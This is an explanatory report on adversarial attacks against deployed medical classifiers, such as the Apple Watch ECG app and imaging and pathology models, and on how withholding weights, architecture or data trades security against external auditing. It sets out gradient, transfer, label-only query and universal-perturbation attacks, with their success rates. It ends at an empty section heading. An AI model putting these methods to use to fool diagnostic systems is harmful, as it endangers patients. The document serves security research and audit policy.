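# Restricting access to deployed medical AI: what it does for security and what it costs external auditing

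## What can be withheld, from whom, and against which attacks

A clinical classifier is a model that assigns a medical input, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a scan, to a category or a risk score. Many reach hospitals and consumers as closed systems, meaning that nobody outside the company has the code, the training data or the weights (the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up a trained model). Companies have commercial and privacy reasons for this, and there is also a security reason. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) recommends that developers of security-critical systems avoid "disclosure of design specifications", because an attacker who knows the design can build a closer imitation of the model and practise attacks on it. But the same knowledge also helps people who only want to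 find out whether the model works.

### One ECG classifier and what its maker can withhold

The Apple Watch's ECG app is a good running example because Apple has documented it fairly fully. The wearer holds a finger to the watch's crown for 30 seconds, the watch records a single-lead ECG, and a classifier labels the recording as sinus rhythm (normal), atrial fibrillation, high or low heart rate, or inconclusive. Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular beating of the heart's upper chambers and a leading cause of stroke. The FDA, the US regulator, cleared one version of the app on 8 October 2020 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*). In a validation paper from that December, Apple (2020) calls the classifier "a proprietary algorithm" and does not say what kind of model it is.

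Apple could release or withhold seven things. One is the raw signal, the measured data as the model receives it, which here is a series of voltages. Apple releases this signal. Its documentation page for app developers, *HKElectrocardiogram*, describes read-only access to the voltages, the sampling frequency and the label. Google's health interface provides much the same access.

Query access, the ability to submit an input of one's choosing and see the output, can also be withheld. Under the rules in Apple's *HKElectrocardiogramType*, an app may ask to read ECGs but cannot save new ones to the phone's health store, so a developer cannot use the store to feed a file of voltages to the classifier. Anyone with a watch can still record their own heart. The output score, the number (such as a probability) from which a model derives its label, can be withheld too. Developers get the result "in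 the form of a classification", as Apple put it when it opened the recordings to them, and the documentation lists no score.

Apple keeps the model's weights, architecture and training data private. It has disclosed only part of the validation evidence behind the performance figures, publishing tables of counts from its trials but not the individual recordings with the cardiologists' readings.

### Who the outsiders are

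Bortsova and colleagues describe who might want a wrong label. A clinic paid per procedure could push diagnoses towards needless treatment, an insurer could push reimbursement decisions towards paying less, and a drug company could tilt the outcome of a trial. Many of these fraudsters would already be inside the healthcare system, with legitimate access to the files. An intruder instead breaches the server and takes or alters whatever is on it, whether or not anyone meant to publish it.

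The other outsiders mean no harm. Patients want their own data, and sometimes a second opinion on it. Hospitals want to know whether a product works on the people they treat. Academic researchers want to test claims in print. Auditors examine a system against set criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors the company hires from third parties it does not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. Unlike the rest, regulators can ask for documents as a condition of sale. For instance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the security documentation the agency recommends that makers include in their submissions.

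*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that each kind of auditor typically gets. A company's own teams can see everything, trusted third parties see part of the internals, regulators see part or all of them, and external researchers and civil society see only inputs and outputs. Access therefore depends on how close auditors are to the company rather than how dangerous they are, so a university cardiologist gets about the same access as a stranger who wishes the company harm.

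A company that doesn't publish its model's weights keeps them from fraudsters and academics alike, but it can still show them to an auditor under contract. This is controlled access, in which named parties get access under technical or legal limits instead of through public release. A restriction can also apply to particular actions. Apple lets any app read ECG recordings with the user's permission but doesn't let apps write them. This prevents researchers from submitting test inputs, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls a hospital's server, because the rule applies only to phone apps.

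### The harms that secrecy is meant to prevent

The most discussed harm that openness could cause is misclassification through an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it while a human reader sees no relevant change. A cardiologist would still read atrial fibrillation in the altered ECG, but the app would report sinus rhythm. Another harm is copying. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "model extraction" for attacks that draw out information about a model's weights or architecture. The loss is partly commercial, but attackers can also practise on a good copy.

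The remaining harm falls on the patients whose records trained the model. Membership inference means working out from a model whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the data came from a heart failure clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. NIST also lists worse outcomes, such as reconstructing the content of a record.

FDA guidance lists model evasion, model inversion or stealing, and data leakage among the risks, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The summary also mentions data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training set. NIST notes that poisoning requires control over the training data. Letting people read a dataset does not give them that control, so poisoning bears less on the argument about openness. Taylor (2026), in *FDA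 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### The gradient attack, and why it needs the weights

The simplest way to make an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They call it the fast gradient sign method, and it takes one step:

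x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, which for the watch is a list of voltages, and x_adv is the altered input. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: a list of slopes, one per voltage, each showing how fast the loss would rise if that voltage rose slightly. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. ε (epsilon) is the size of the change, which is the same for every voltage, and the attacker chooses it to be too small for anyone to notice. The attack changes the data to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss on fixed data.

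Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how changes too small to see can alter a classifier's output. Their argument carries over to an ECG, shown here with made-up numbers. Suppose a 30-second recording has 500 voltages a second, or 15,000 in all. The classifier multiplies each voltage by a weight and adds up the products, and a positive total means AF. Suppose also that every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 per millivolt and the recording's total is −0.5, so it is labelled normal. An attacker then shifts each voltage by 0.005 millivolts (a twentieth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper), up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each product rises by only 0.00005, but all 15,000 rise together, so the total increases by 0.75, to 0.25, and the label changes to AF. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, and would typically move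 the total by about 0.006.

The attacker therefore needs to know 15,000 plus and minus signs. For a linear model, these are the signs of the weights. For a neural network, they come from backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through every layer, multiplying by that layer's weights, and so requires both the weights and the architecture. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) states the same requirement before showing how to avoid it.

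Most later attacks refine this step. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the general problem as finding a change δ, with no element larger than ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes many small gradient steps and trims the result back inside the ε limit after each one. Both methods work on real networks, including ECG models, as *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) and other papers report.

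Developers can also defend a model without secrecy, by training it on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwriting classifier on its own adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST warns that this kind of training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Attacking without the weights

White-box access means access to a model's weights, gradients, activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and architecture. Black-box access allows only submitting inputs and seeing outputs.

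Papers define these terms differently. NIST counts an attack as black-box even when the attacker sees the model's confidence scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes output probabilities as grey-box access, meaning limited access to a model's inner workings. Bortsova and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who never query the target. A successful attack reported as black-box may therefore have used confidence scores, only labels, or no outputs from the target, and anyone judging how much protection secrecy gave has to check which.

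An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can train a surrogate to stand in for it and run the gradient attack on the surrogate instead. The result often fools the target too, because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between the classes. This is called a transfer attack when the attacker does not query the target first. A surrogate needs training data, preferably data like the target's, and this is the main reason to think that a public training set or a published architecture might help an attacker who will never see the weights.

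In a query attack, the attacker learns from the target model's own answers. If the model returns scores, a crude method is to nudge one voltage up and then down and see how the score changes. This gives one slope for every two queries, so the ECG above would take 30,000. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can still start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary.

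Papernot and colleagues combined the two ideas. They had the target label a handful of inputs, trained a surrogate on the answers, used the surrogate's gradients to choose new inputs for the target to label, and repeated the process. An online service whose internals they never saw misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with the surrogate. This was a query attack because the surrogate learned from the target's answers, though people often cite it as evidence about transfer.

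An attack that relies on repeated queries is harder to run against the watch. Each query takes 30 seconds, so 1,000 of them would take more than eight hours. The attacker would presumably also need a signal generator wired to the electrodes, because a finger can't produce chosen voltages. A classifier that hospitals reach over a network, with no limit on the number of requests, would be much easier to attack this way.

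### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier clears. In the trial of the app's first version, cardiologists identified AF in 240 of the recordings that the app had labelled as either AF or sinus rhythm. The app had labelled 236 of these as AF, a sensitivity of 98.3%. It correctly labelled 238 of 239 recordings in sinus rhythm, a specificity of 99.6%.

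Those figures are very good, but they leave out the recordings on which the app gave no verdict, which Apple also reports. With the unreadable and unclassifiable recordings included in the denominator, the app found AF in 236 of 277 people who had it (85.2%) and sinus rhythm in 238 of 263 (90.5%). In the trial of the second version, cardiologists saw some other rhythm or an out-of-range heart rate in 69 results, and the app labelled 37 of them AF. The headline specificity of 99.3% excludes all 69 because it covers only people in sinus rhythm. Outsiders can work this out only because Apple chose to publish the full table, and validation records are meant to allow this kind of checking.

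Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the maker sets the cut-off between the labels, but AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three patients with AF score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sensitivity is two in three and the specificity is three in four. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 makes the sensitivity perfect without reducing the specificity, but someone who saw only the labels would never discover this. An attacker who can push sick patients' scores down and healthy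 patients' scores up can also drive the AUC below 0.5.

### Validating, reproducing and auditing

People who ask for openness want different things from it, and they do not all need the weights.

External validation means measuring a model's performance on patients from outside its development data. To do this, a hospital needs recordings in the model's input format, a way to run the model on them, and its own cardiologists to determine the right answers. It does not need the model's internals. For the watch, the ban on writing recordings to the health store means that a hospital with ten thousand stored ECGs cannot use the store to run the classifier on them. It would have to do what Apple did and enrol patients, recording each one on the watch and a clinical machine at the same time, which is possible but slow and expensive.

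Reproducing a published result is a different task, and it has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is rerunning the finished model on the original test recordings to check the reported number, which requires the validation records and either the weights or query access. The strong form is retraining the model from scratch, which requires the training data, the architecture and the details of the training procedure.

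An external audit is an examination of a system by a party independent of its maker, and it may cover performance, bias, security or development records. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum, because it gives evidence about the model on sale, whereas the same training data can produce many models that behave differently. They compare it to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect the parts. They concede that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues call for more access, including "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and the developer's internal test results. There is some evidence on how much auditors find with access to internals that they would otherwise miss.

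| Item withheld | External validation | Reproduction | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | Needed | Needed | Needed for most tests |
| Ability to query | Needed, unless the outsider has the weights | Needed to rerun, unless the outsider has the weights | Needed as a minimum |
| Output scores | Needed for AUC only | Needed if the published figure is an AUC | Needed to examine cut-offs |
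| Weights | Not needed | One way to rerun the model | Needed for gradient attacks |
| Architecture | Not needed | Needed to retrain | Needed for gradient attacks |
| Training data | Not needed if the test patients are known to be new | Needed to retrain | Needed to check whom the data leave out |
| Validation records | Not needed | Needed to recompute the figure | Needed to check the maker's claims |

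If the security argument for secrecy is right, withholding each item in this table should make attacks succeed less often. An experiment can test this by fixing a model and a limit ε on the size of the change, then measuring the share of correctly classified inputs that an attacker can flip with and without the item. If an attacker with the weights flips 95 recordings in 100 and one with only a surrogate flips 90, hiding the weights lowers attack success by 5 percentage points. If the second attacker flips only 20, the reduction is 75 points. For each item, this reduction has to be weighed against the checks that nobody outside the company can then carry out by any route.

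## Experiments in which the attacker lacks the weights, the architecture or the training data

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the reply

Cryptographers have argued for well over a century about whether a system's security may depend on keeping its design secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole a military cipher system. Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used," as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Only the key has to stay secret. It is a short string that users choose and can change within minutes if it leaks, whereas redesigning a cipher takes longer.

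Researchers who test classifiers have mostly adopted this rule. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers to assume that the attacker knows completely how a defence works, though they accept that a defence may keep some limited information secret. A model that passes such a test should also withstand attackers who know less. If it has been tested only against attackers without this knowledge, it might fail once a former employee reveals how it works.

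The reply is that real attackers usually know less, and that finding out takes time and money. Hall and colleagues, who favour transparency, concede that attackers may well have a harder time if a maker builds in the best available defences and then keeps them secret. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and because somebody can still find a hidden flaw. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) is more sympathetic to concealment. The attacker already has an advantage, because a defender has to guard every route while an attacker needs only one, and the paper considers whether concealment could offset it.

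It is not obvious which parts of a classifier correspond to a cipher's design and which to its key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a classifier with an actual key, a secret block that the attacker lacks even if they know the architecture, have the training data and can watch the outputs. An ordinary classifier has no such block, and the nearest thing it has to a key is its weights. Weights make a poor key because an attacker can do damage with a surrogate that only roughly resembles the target, whereas a cipher key with a few wrong digits is useless. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that attackers with surrogate models easily got round defences that tried to hide the gradient. Experiments are needed to establish how rough the resemblance can be before the attack stops working.

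### Three imaging tasks, with and without a matching surrogate

The security argument needs experiments like that of Bortsova and colleagues, who varied what the attacker's surrogate model had in common with the target classifier and measured how much damage the attacks did. The attacker can alter images just before the target reads them but cannot query it or see its weights. An attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer.

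They chose three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) in 88,702 photographs of the retina, labelling 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays, and detecting the spread of breast cancer in 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue. For each task they set aside test images and divided the rest into two halves. They then trained two widely used networks, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121. A surrogate could have the target's architecture or the other one, and could be trained on the target's half of the images or the other half. They trained some surrogates on only half of the images in that other half.

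The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and its many-step version, projected gradient descent. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and ε was 0.02, so no pixel changed by more than 1% of the range, or about 2.5 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The researchers chose this size by comparing original and altered images by eye. The changes were almost invisible in the retina and tissue images and faintly visible in the X-rays. They say a blinded test with doctors would have been the best check, but they did not run one. They also checked that the pattern of the changes mattered by shuffling the same changes to random positions, which left the AUC for eye disease at 0.85, compared with 0.86 with no attack.

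That 0.86 is for eye-disease models trained from random initial weights. When the surrogate had the same architecture and training images as the target, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The AUC was 0.66 when both differed, and 0.80 when the attacker also had half as many images.

The best-informed attacker lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, a drop of 0.42. An attacker with the wrong architecture and the wrong images lowers it to 0.66, a drop of 0.20. Denying the attacker the right architecture and images therefore prevents 52% of the damage. With half as many images, the attacker lowers the AUC by only 0.06, and the share of damage prevented rises to 86%. The table gives the AUC for each task, with the share of damage prevented in brackets.

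| What the surrogate shares with the target | Eye disease | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Architecture and training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Architecture only | 0.56 (29%) | 0.56 (30%) | 0.67 (57%) |
| Training images only | 0.55 (26%) | 0.64 (59%) | 0.71 (65%) |
| Neither | 0.66 (52%) | 0.65 (63%) | 0.74 (72%) |
| Neither, and half as many images | 0.80 (86%) | 0.69 (78%) | 0.71 (65%) |

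For chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue, the architecture matters more than the images. An attacker with the wrong architecture gains little from having the target's own training images, which lower the AUC only from 0.65 to 0.64 for X-rays and from 0.74 to 0.71 for tissue. On these two tasks, a maker who kept the architecture secret could have published the training images with little loss of security, leaving privacy aside. For eye disease, the architecture and the images matter about equally, and publishing the images would have lowered the AUC by 0.11.

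The last row, where the attacker has fewer images, gives the strongest support for secrecy in two of the tasks. But makers have the least control over this condition, because the number of images an attacker has depends on what other people have published. The 88,702 retina photographs, for example, came from a public competition. On lymph-node tissue, the attack even worked slightly better with fewer images.

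The weights were hidden in every row, so the 0.42 is damage that hiding them did not prevent. The figures also average over both attack methods and both architectures, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked better. An AUC of 0.66 is still poor, because the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one only about two times in three when the attacker has altered both images.

In the best-informed case, the target and surrogate started from different random numbers, so an attacker holding the surrogate did not have the target's weights. The attack still reduced the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. Someone who stole a model would be in roughly the same position if its owner then retrained it from scratch on the same data. Weights therefore work badly as a secret key, because replacing them by retraining would leave much of the weakness in place.

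### When both models start from the same public weights

Developers of medical classifiers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, rather than from random weights. They then continue training it on medical images. For eye disease, this pretraining raised the AUC without an attack from 0.86 to 0.94, but it also made the classifier far easier to attack. When target and surrogate both started from ImageNet weights and had the same architecture, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that practically every sick patient ranked below every healthy one. When their architectures differed, the AUC fell to 0.24, so the classifier still ranked a sick patient below a healthy one in about three of four comparisons. Hiding the architecture thus prevented about a quarter of the drop in AUC, much as before.

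In those runs, the surrogate was trained on the target's own images. Bortsova and colleagues also tested whether private training data protects a pretrained target. They trained targets on only 3,906 retina photographs, as a company with a small private collection might, and surrogates on 39,028 others. The pretrained target's AUC was 0.88 before the attack. It fell to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45, still below chance, when the architecture differed. In the second case, the attacker lacked the weights and the training images and had guessed the architecture wrongly.

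The results for the other tasks were much less alarming. In the same small-data test with a different architecture, the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for chest X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.75 for lymph-node tissue. In the larger tissue experiment, pretraining made attacks transfer less well. The eye-disease result therefore shows that secrecy about design and data can fail badly, but not how often it does.

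To see why shared starting weights help the attacker, it is useful to ask what a transferred change does to the target. For a small change, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

Δ L_target ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · gᵢ

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th input value and gᵢ is the slope of the target's loss with respect to that value. In a transfer attack with the fast gradient sign method, the sign of each δᵢ comes from the surrogate's slope instead. Wherever the two models' slopes have the same sign, the change raises the target's loss, and wherever they differ, it lowers it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) gives the same explanation for much newer models: an attack transfers when its direction also increases the target's loss.

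The made-up ECG classifier from the previous section shows how closely a surrogate has to agree with the target. Knowing all 15,000 signs let the attacker raise the total by 0.75, when 0.5 was enough to change the label. If the surrogate gets a share p of the signs right, the total rises by 0.75 × (2p − 1), so p has to exceed five-sixths, or about 83%, for the attack to work. A surrogate that gets about 60% of the signs right raises the total by 0.15, and the attack fails. The attacker can make up for this by making the changes 3.3 times as big, or about a sixth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper.

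So in this simple case secrecy raises the attacker's risk of being noticed. Something similar happened with the real images. On lymph-node tissue, tripling ε from 0.02 to 0.06 lowered the AUC under the one-step attack from 0.56 to 0.33, but it also made the changes noticeable. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers may not be very easy to attack without access to the model, contrary to what an earlier study of white-box attacks had suggested.

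Two networks that begin with identical weights already respond to mostly the same things. Training on medical images then changes each of them fairly little, because pretrained networks settle quickly, so their slopes still tend to be similar at the end. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks also transferred better between pretrained networks with different architectures, which can't begin with identical weights. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks also retain features learned from the ImageNet photographs, which two architectures can share. They point out that the effect was largest where pretraining had helped accuracy most (eye disease), smaller where it had helped a little (X-rays), and reversed where it had not helped at all (tissue). This pattern fits their explanation, but it covers only three tasks.

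A mismatch in starting weights protects the target well. When the attacker used a surrogate trained from random weights against the pretrained eye-disease model, the AUC fell from 0.94 to only 0.80 with the same architecture and 0.86 with a different one. But ImageNet pretraining is so common that an attacker would try it first. The maker could start from random weights instead, though the AUC would then be 0.86 even without an attack, the same as the pretrained model's AUC when the surrogate differed in both starting weights and architecture.

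### The advice to hide the design and publish the evaluation

Bortsova and colleagues advise makers of deployed systems whose users may have both a motive to manipulate the output and a chance to alter the input unnoticed. They recommend that these makers limit what they tell the public about the architecture and starting weights, and avoid naming the public datasets they used or giving detailed information about the patients, scanners and imaging protocols in the training data. They also recommend custom architectures, private data and random starting weights where these don't reduce accuracy too much. These measures are meant to complement explicit defences. However, the researchers advise against hiding how the system was evaluated or withholding descriptions of the test datasets, because that would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe and works as well as it should.

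They make one exception, when a company or an organisation working with it privately tests a closed product's resistance to attack. In that case, they would not advise publishing which attacks the testers tried and with what settings. An outsider would then know how accurate the product is but could not judge how thoroughly anyone had tried to fool it.

The experiments only partly support the advice to hide the design. Attacks work less well when the surrogate differs from the target, but secrecy produces a difference only if the attacker guesses wrong. Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 were both standard choices, and an attacker who didn't know which one the target used could train one of each. Hiding an unusual design would help more than hiding a standard one, which is perhaps why the researchers also recommend custom components.

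The case for hiding details of the patients and scanners has even less support. Both halves of each dataset came from the same source, so no run tested an attacker who did not know what kind of patient or scanner was involved. Patient details are also among the most useful information for outsiders, because a hospital that does not know whose scans trained a model has little basis for expecting the model to work on its own patients.

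The researchers argue for publishing the evaluation but don't test the effect of doing so, since none of their experiments varied whether the attacker had a description of the test procedure. Their argument is plausible, because a gradient attack doesn't depend on knowing how many cardiologists or radiologists read the test cases. But test data often come from the same place as training data, as they did in these experiments, so a full description of the test set reveals much of what the maker was supposed to hide about the training set. A maker could avoid this by testing on patients from other hospitals and describing those patients, which would also be better evidence of performance.

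### What later attacks have changed

These experiments are now several years old. Researchers have since attacked larger models with better methods, and have looked more closely at the hidden advantages that attackers have in the laboratory. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attack methods and finds that in most cases the surrogate and the target were trained on overlapping images and sorted them into the same categories. A real attacker might have neither advantage. Bortsova and colleagues had made a similar complaint about medical imaging, where every earlier black-box study they knew of used the same training data for both models.

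Jalwana and colleagues measured how much an attack benefits when the attacker's surrogate models share the target's training images and categories. They collected about two million pictures from the web, trained surrogates on selections of them, and attacked models that other people had trained on ImageNet. They then repeated the attack with surrogates that shared the targets' images and all 1,000 of their categories. A group of three surrogate networks lowered the targets' accuracy by up to 54% without the shared knowledge and by 58% with it. For two groups of four networks, the figures rose from 57% to 68% and from 61% to 72% when the knowledge was shared. The unstated assumption that attackers have this knowledge had therefore inflated the results, but well-equipped attackers without it still caused most of the fall in accuracy. The number of categories changed along with the images, so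 the difference can't be attributed to the images alone. Cruder attackers did much worse, and a single surrogate that could only tell one kind of object from everything else lowered accuracy by about 21%. The experiments used everyday photographs, and the loss from missing data could be larger or smaller in medicine.

The choice of attack can matter more than what the maker hides. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) attacked models that outline organs in three-dimensional scans. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by how well its outline overlapped the correct one. On abdominal CT scans, projected gradient descent lowered the score of the UNet network by 44 points when the attacker had its weights. The same altered scans lowered the scores of five other networks by an average of 1 point. Going by this attack,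 withholding the weights and architecture prevents about 97% of the damage.

Malik and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the scan's frequency components instead of its individual points. It lowered UNet's score by 56 points and the other networks' scores by 43, so withholding the same information removed only about 23% of the damage. The comparison with projected gradient descent is inexact because the two attacks limited the size of the change in different ways, and the frequency attack had no such advantage on scans of head and neck tumours. Still, testing only with projected gradient descent would have made secrecy seem far more protective than it was. All the networks were trained on the same scans, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping training data private helps.

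Public starting weights have become more important as medical AI has moved to foundation models, large networks that developers train once on a huge collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked seven foundation models that read images of tissue. Using 900 images and one of the models, UNI2-h, they took about 13 minutes on one graphics card to prepare a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 12%, about the level of random guessing among nine tissue types. It also reduced accuracy on models not used to prepare it, from 97% to 26% on Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% on Prov-GigaPath.

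The changes were up to 20 brightness steps out of 255, compared with about 2.5 in the earlier experiments. Random noise of the same size did almost no harm. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. They argue that proprietary diagnostic systems are also at risk, which goes somewhat beyond their tests, because all seven models were public and had the same general type of architecture. The pattern was also much less effective on images from a different collection of tumours, where accuracy fell by about 20%.

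In each test, a small classifier on top of the foundation model turned its output into a tissue type. Wang and colleagues prepared the pattern without using that classifier. They made the foundation model's internal description of the altered image as unlike the original description as they could, and the classifier failed as a result. A company that builds a product on an unmodified public foundation model and keeps only its own top layer secret is therefore hiding a part that this attacker does not need. Concealing which foundation model the product uses would not help much either, because a pattern prepared on several models at once transferred more broadly to models outside the group, although it did less damage to each model within it.

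The newest experiments concern vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, altered 1,000 medical images only outside the diagnostically important region. They used four public models as surrogates and had a language model score the resulting misdiagnoses from 0 to 1. With changes of up to 16 brightness steps, the score was about 0.74 on the openly available QwenVL and between 0.46 and 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model from 2025.

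The attackers did not use the weights of any target, open or closed, so this comparison doesn't measure whether withholding weights makes a model safer. Of the three models tested in detail, MedVLM-R1, a specialised medical model, had the lowest score, 0.39. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the resistance of both MedVLM-R1 and Gemini to their lengthy reasoning before answering. Reducing the size of the change from 16 steps to 4 lowered the score on Gemini to 0.33.

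Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, attacked systems that look up medical reports relevant to an X-ray and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. They altered 100 normal chest X-rays in order to get reports of pneumonia, using surrogates that differed in architecture and training data from the component that does the looking up. They report an average success rate of over 90% with suitable settings. With changes of only 2 brightness steps, close to the size that Bortsova and colleagues used, the result depended almost entirely on that component. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against one called PMC-CLIP, 48% against BiomedCLIP and 14% against MONET. At 32 steps all three were above 85%. (These figures are for answers written by a medical language model, LLaVA-Med. Another language model judged each success, and it agreed with human annotators on 96.6% of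 a sample of 500 reports.)

The new method of Shang and colleagues succeeded 63% of the time against a MONET-based system at 8 steps, with no access to its weights. Two earlier attacks that also combine several surrogates each succeeded 2% of the time with changes of the same size. Much of the apparent protection from secrecy came from the weakness of the older attacks, and a maker who had tested the system with them would have thought it very safe.

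## Experiments in which the attacker can query the model or obtain its weights

### An ECG classifier that returns only labels

A transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate happens to match the target. An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on that match, because they can use the target's outputs to find the boundary between one label and another.

Even if the classifier returns only labels, the attacker can start from a normal recording and make it look more and more like one of AF while the label stays "normal". Hiding the weights makes this slower but doesn't prevent it. An answer with two possible labels carries at most one bit of information, so learning all 15,000 signs in the made-up ECG example would take at least 15,000 queries. (An attacker can manage with fewer, since some of the signs can be wrong.)

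*Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier* (Lam, Quan and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of attack on an open-source neural network that sorts single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, AF, other rhythms and noise. The recordings came from a set of 8,528 released by a public competition. For each of the 12 combinations of original and desired label, the researchers picked ten pairs of recordings that the network had classified correctly, which gave 120 attacks. They smoothed the changes because unsmoothed ones left the trace visibly jagged. Two physicians checked the altered recordings, and an attack succeeded if the network gave the desired label while physicians still gave the original one.

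The attack succeeded in 118 of 120 cases (98.3%), after an average of 31,564 queries. An earlier white-box attack succeeded every time. Hiding the weights therefore lowered the success rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and both failures were attempts to get another rhythm classified as noise. But the experiment did not limit the number of queries. On the Apple Watch, where each query takes 30 seconds, 31,564 queries would take about 11 days of continuous recording.

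### One pattern for every image

An attacker can avoid repeating the queries for every image by searching for a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to all images, like the one that fooled the pathology models. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, searched for such patterns by making random changes and keeping those that lowered the model's confidence in its original labels. An attacker needs the confidence scores for this but not the weights. They attacked three standard networks on each of three tasks: sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven types, finding disease in scans of the retina, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

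On the skin images, the best black-box pattern changed the label of about 80% of new images, compared with about 90% for a white-box pattern from an earlier study. A random pattern of the same size changed about 14%. On chest X-rays, the black-box patterns changed at most about 50% of labels, compared with up to 80% with white-box access. Going by these figures, hiding the weights prevents about a ninth of the label changes on skin images and three-eighths on chest X-rays. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because the white-box attacker had 7,000 skin images and the black-box attacker had only 1,000.

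The chest X-ray result is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack's success rate could not go much above 50%. The pattern made the networks label almost everyone as having pneumonia. Half of the test patients did have it and kept the label they already had, so only the healthy patients' labels could change.

Koga and Takemoto also made patterns designed to produce a particular label. Those aimed at pneumonia produced that label for 92% to 98% of X-rays, and those aimed at a serious eye disease did equally well on the retina scans. Patterns meant to make everyone look healthy did no better than random patterns on the retina scans, and on X-rays they worked well against only one of the three networks. With white-box access, attacks aimed at either disease or healthy labels had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

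Hiding the weights therefore gave little protection against a clinic that wants to bill for treating healthy people, but much more against an insurer that wants sick people to look healthy. A single success rate does not show this difference, so a maker who wants to know how much hiding the weights helps has to test the specific error that someone would profit from.

The search could also take up to 10 million queries with 1,000 skin images, because the settings allowed up to 5,000 rounds and each round could try two changes on every image. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little because the attacker can use the finished pattern on any number of images. That is true if the attacker runs the software privately, but the operator of an online service would surely notice millions of requests.

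### Capping and logging queries

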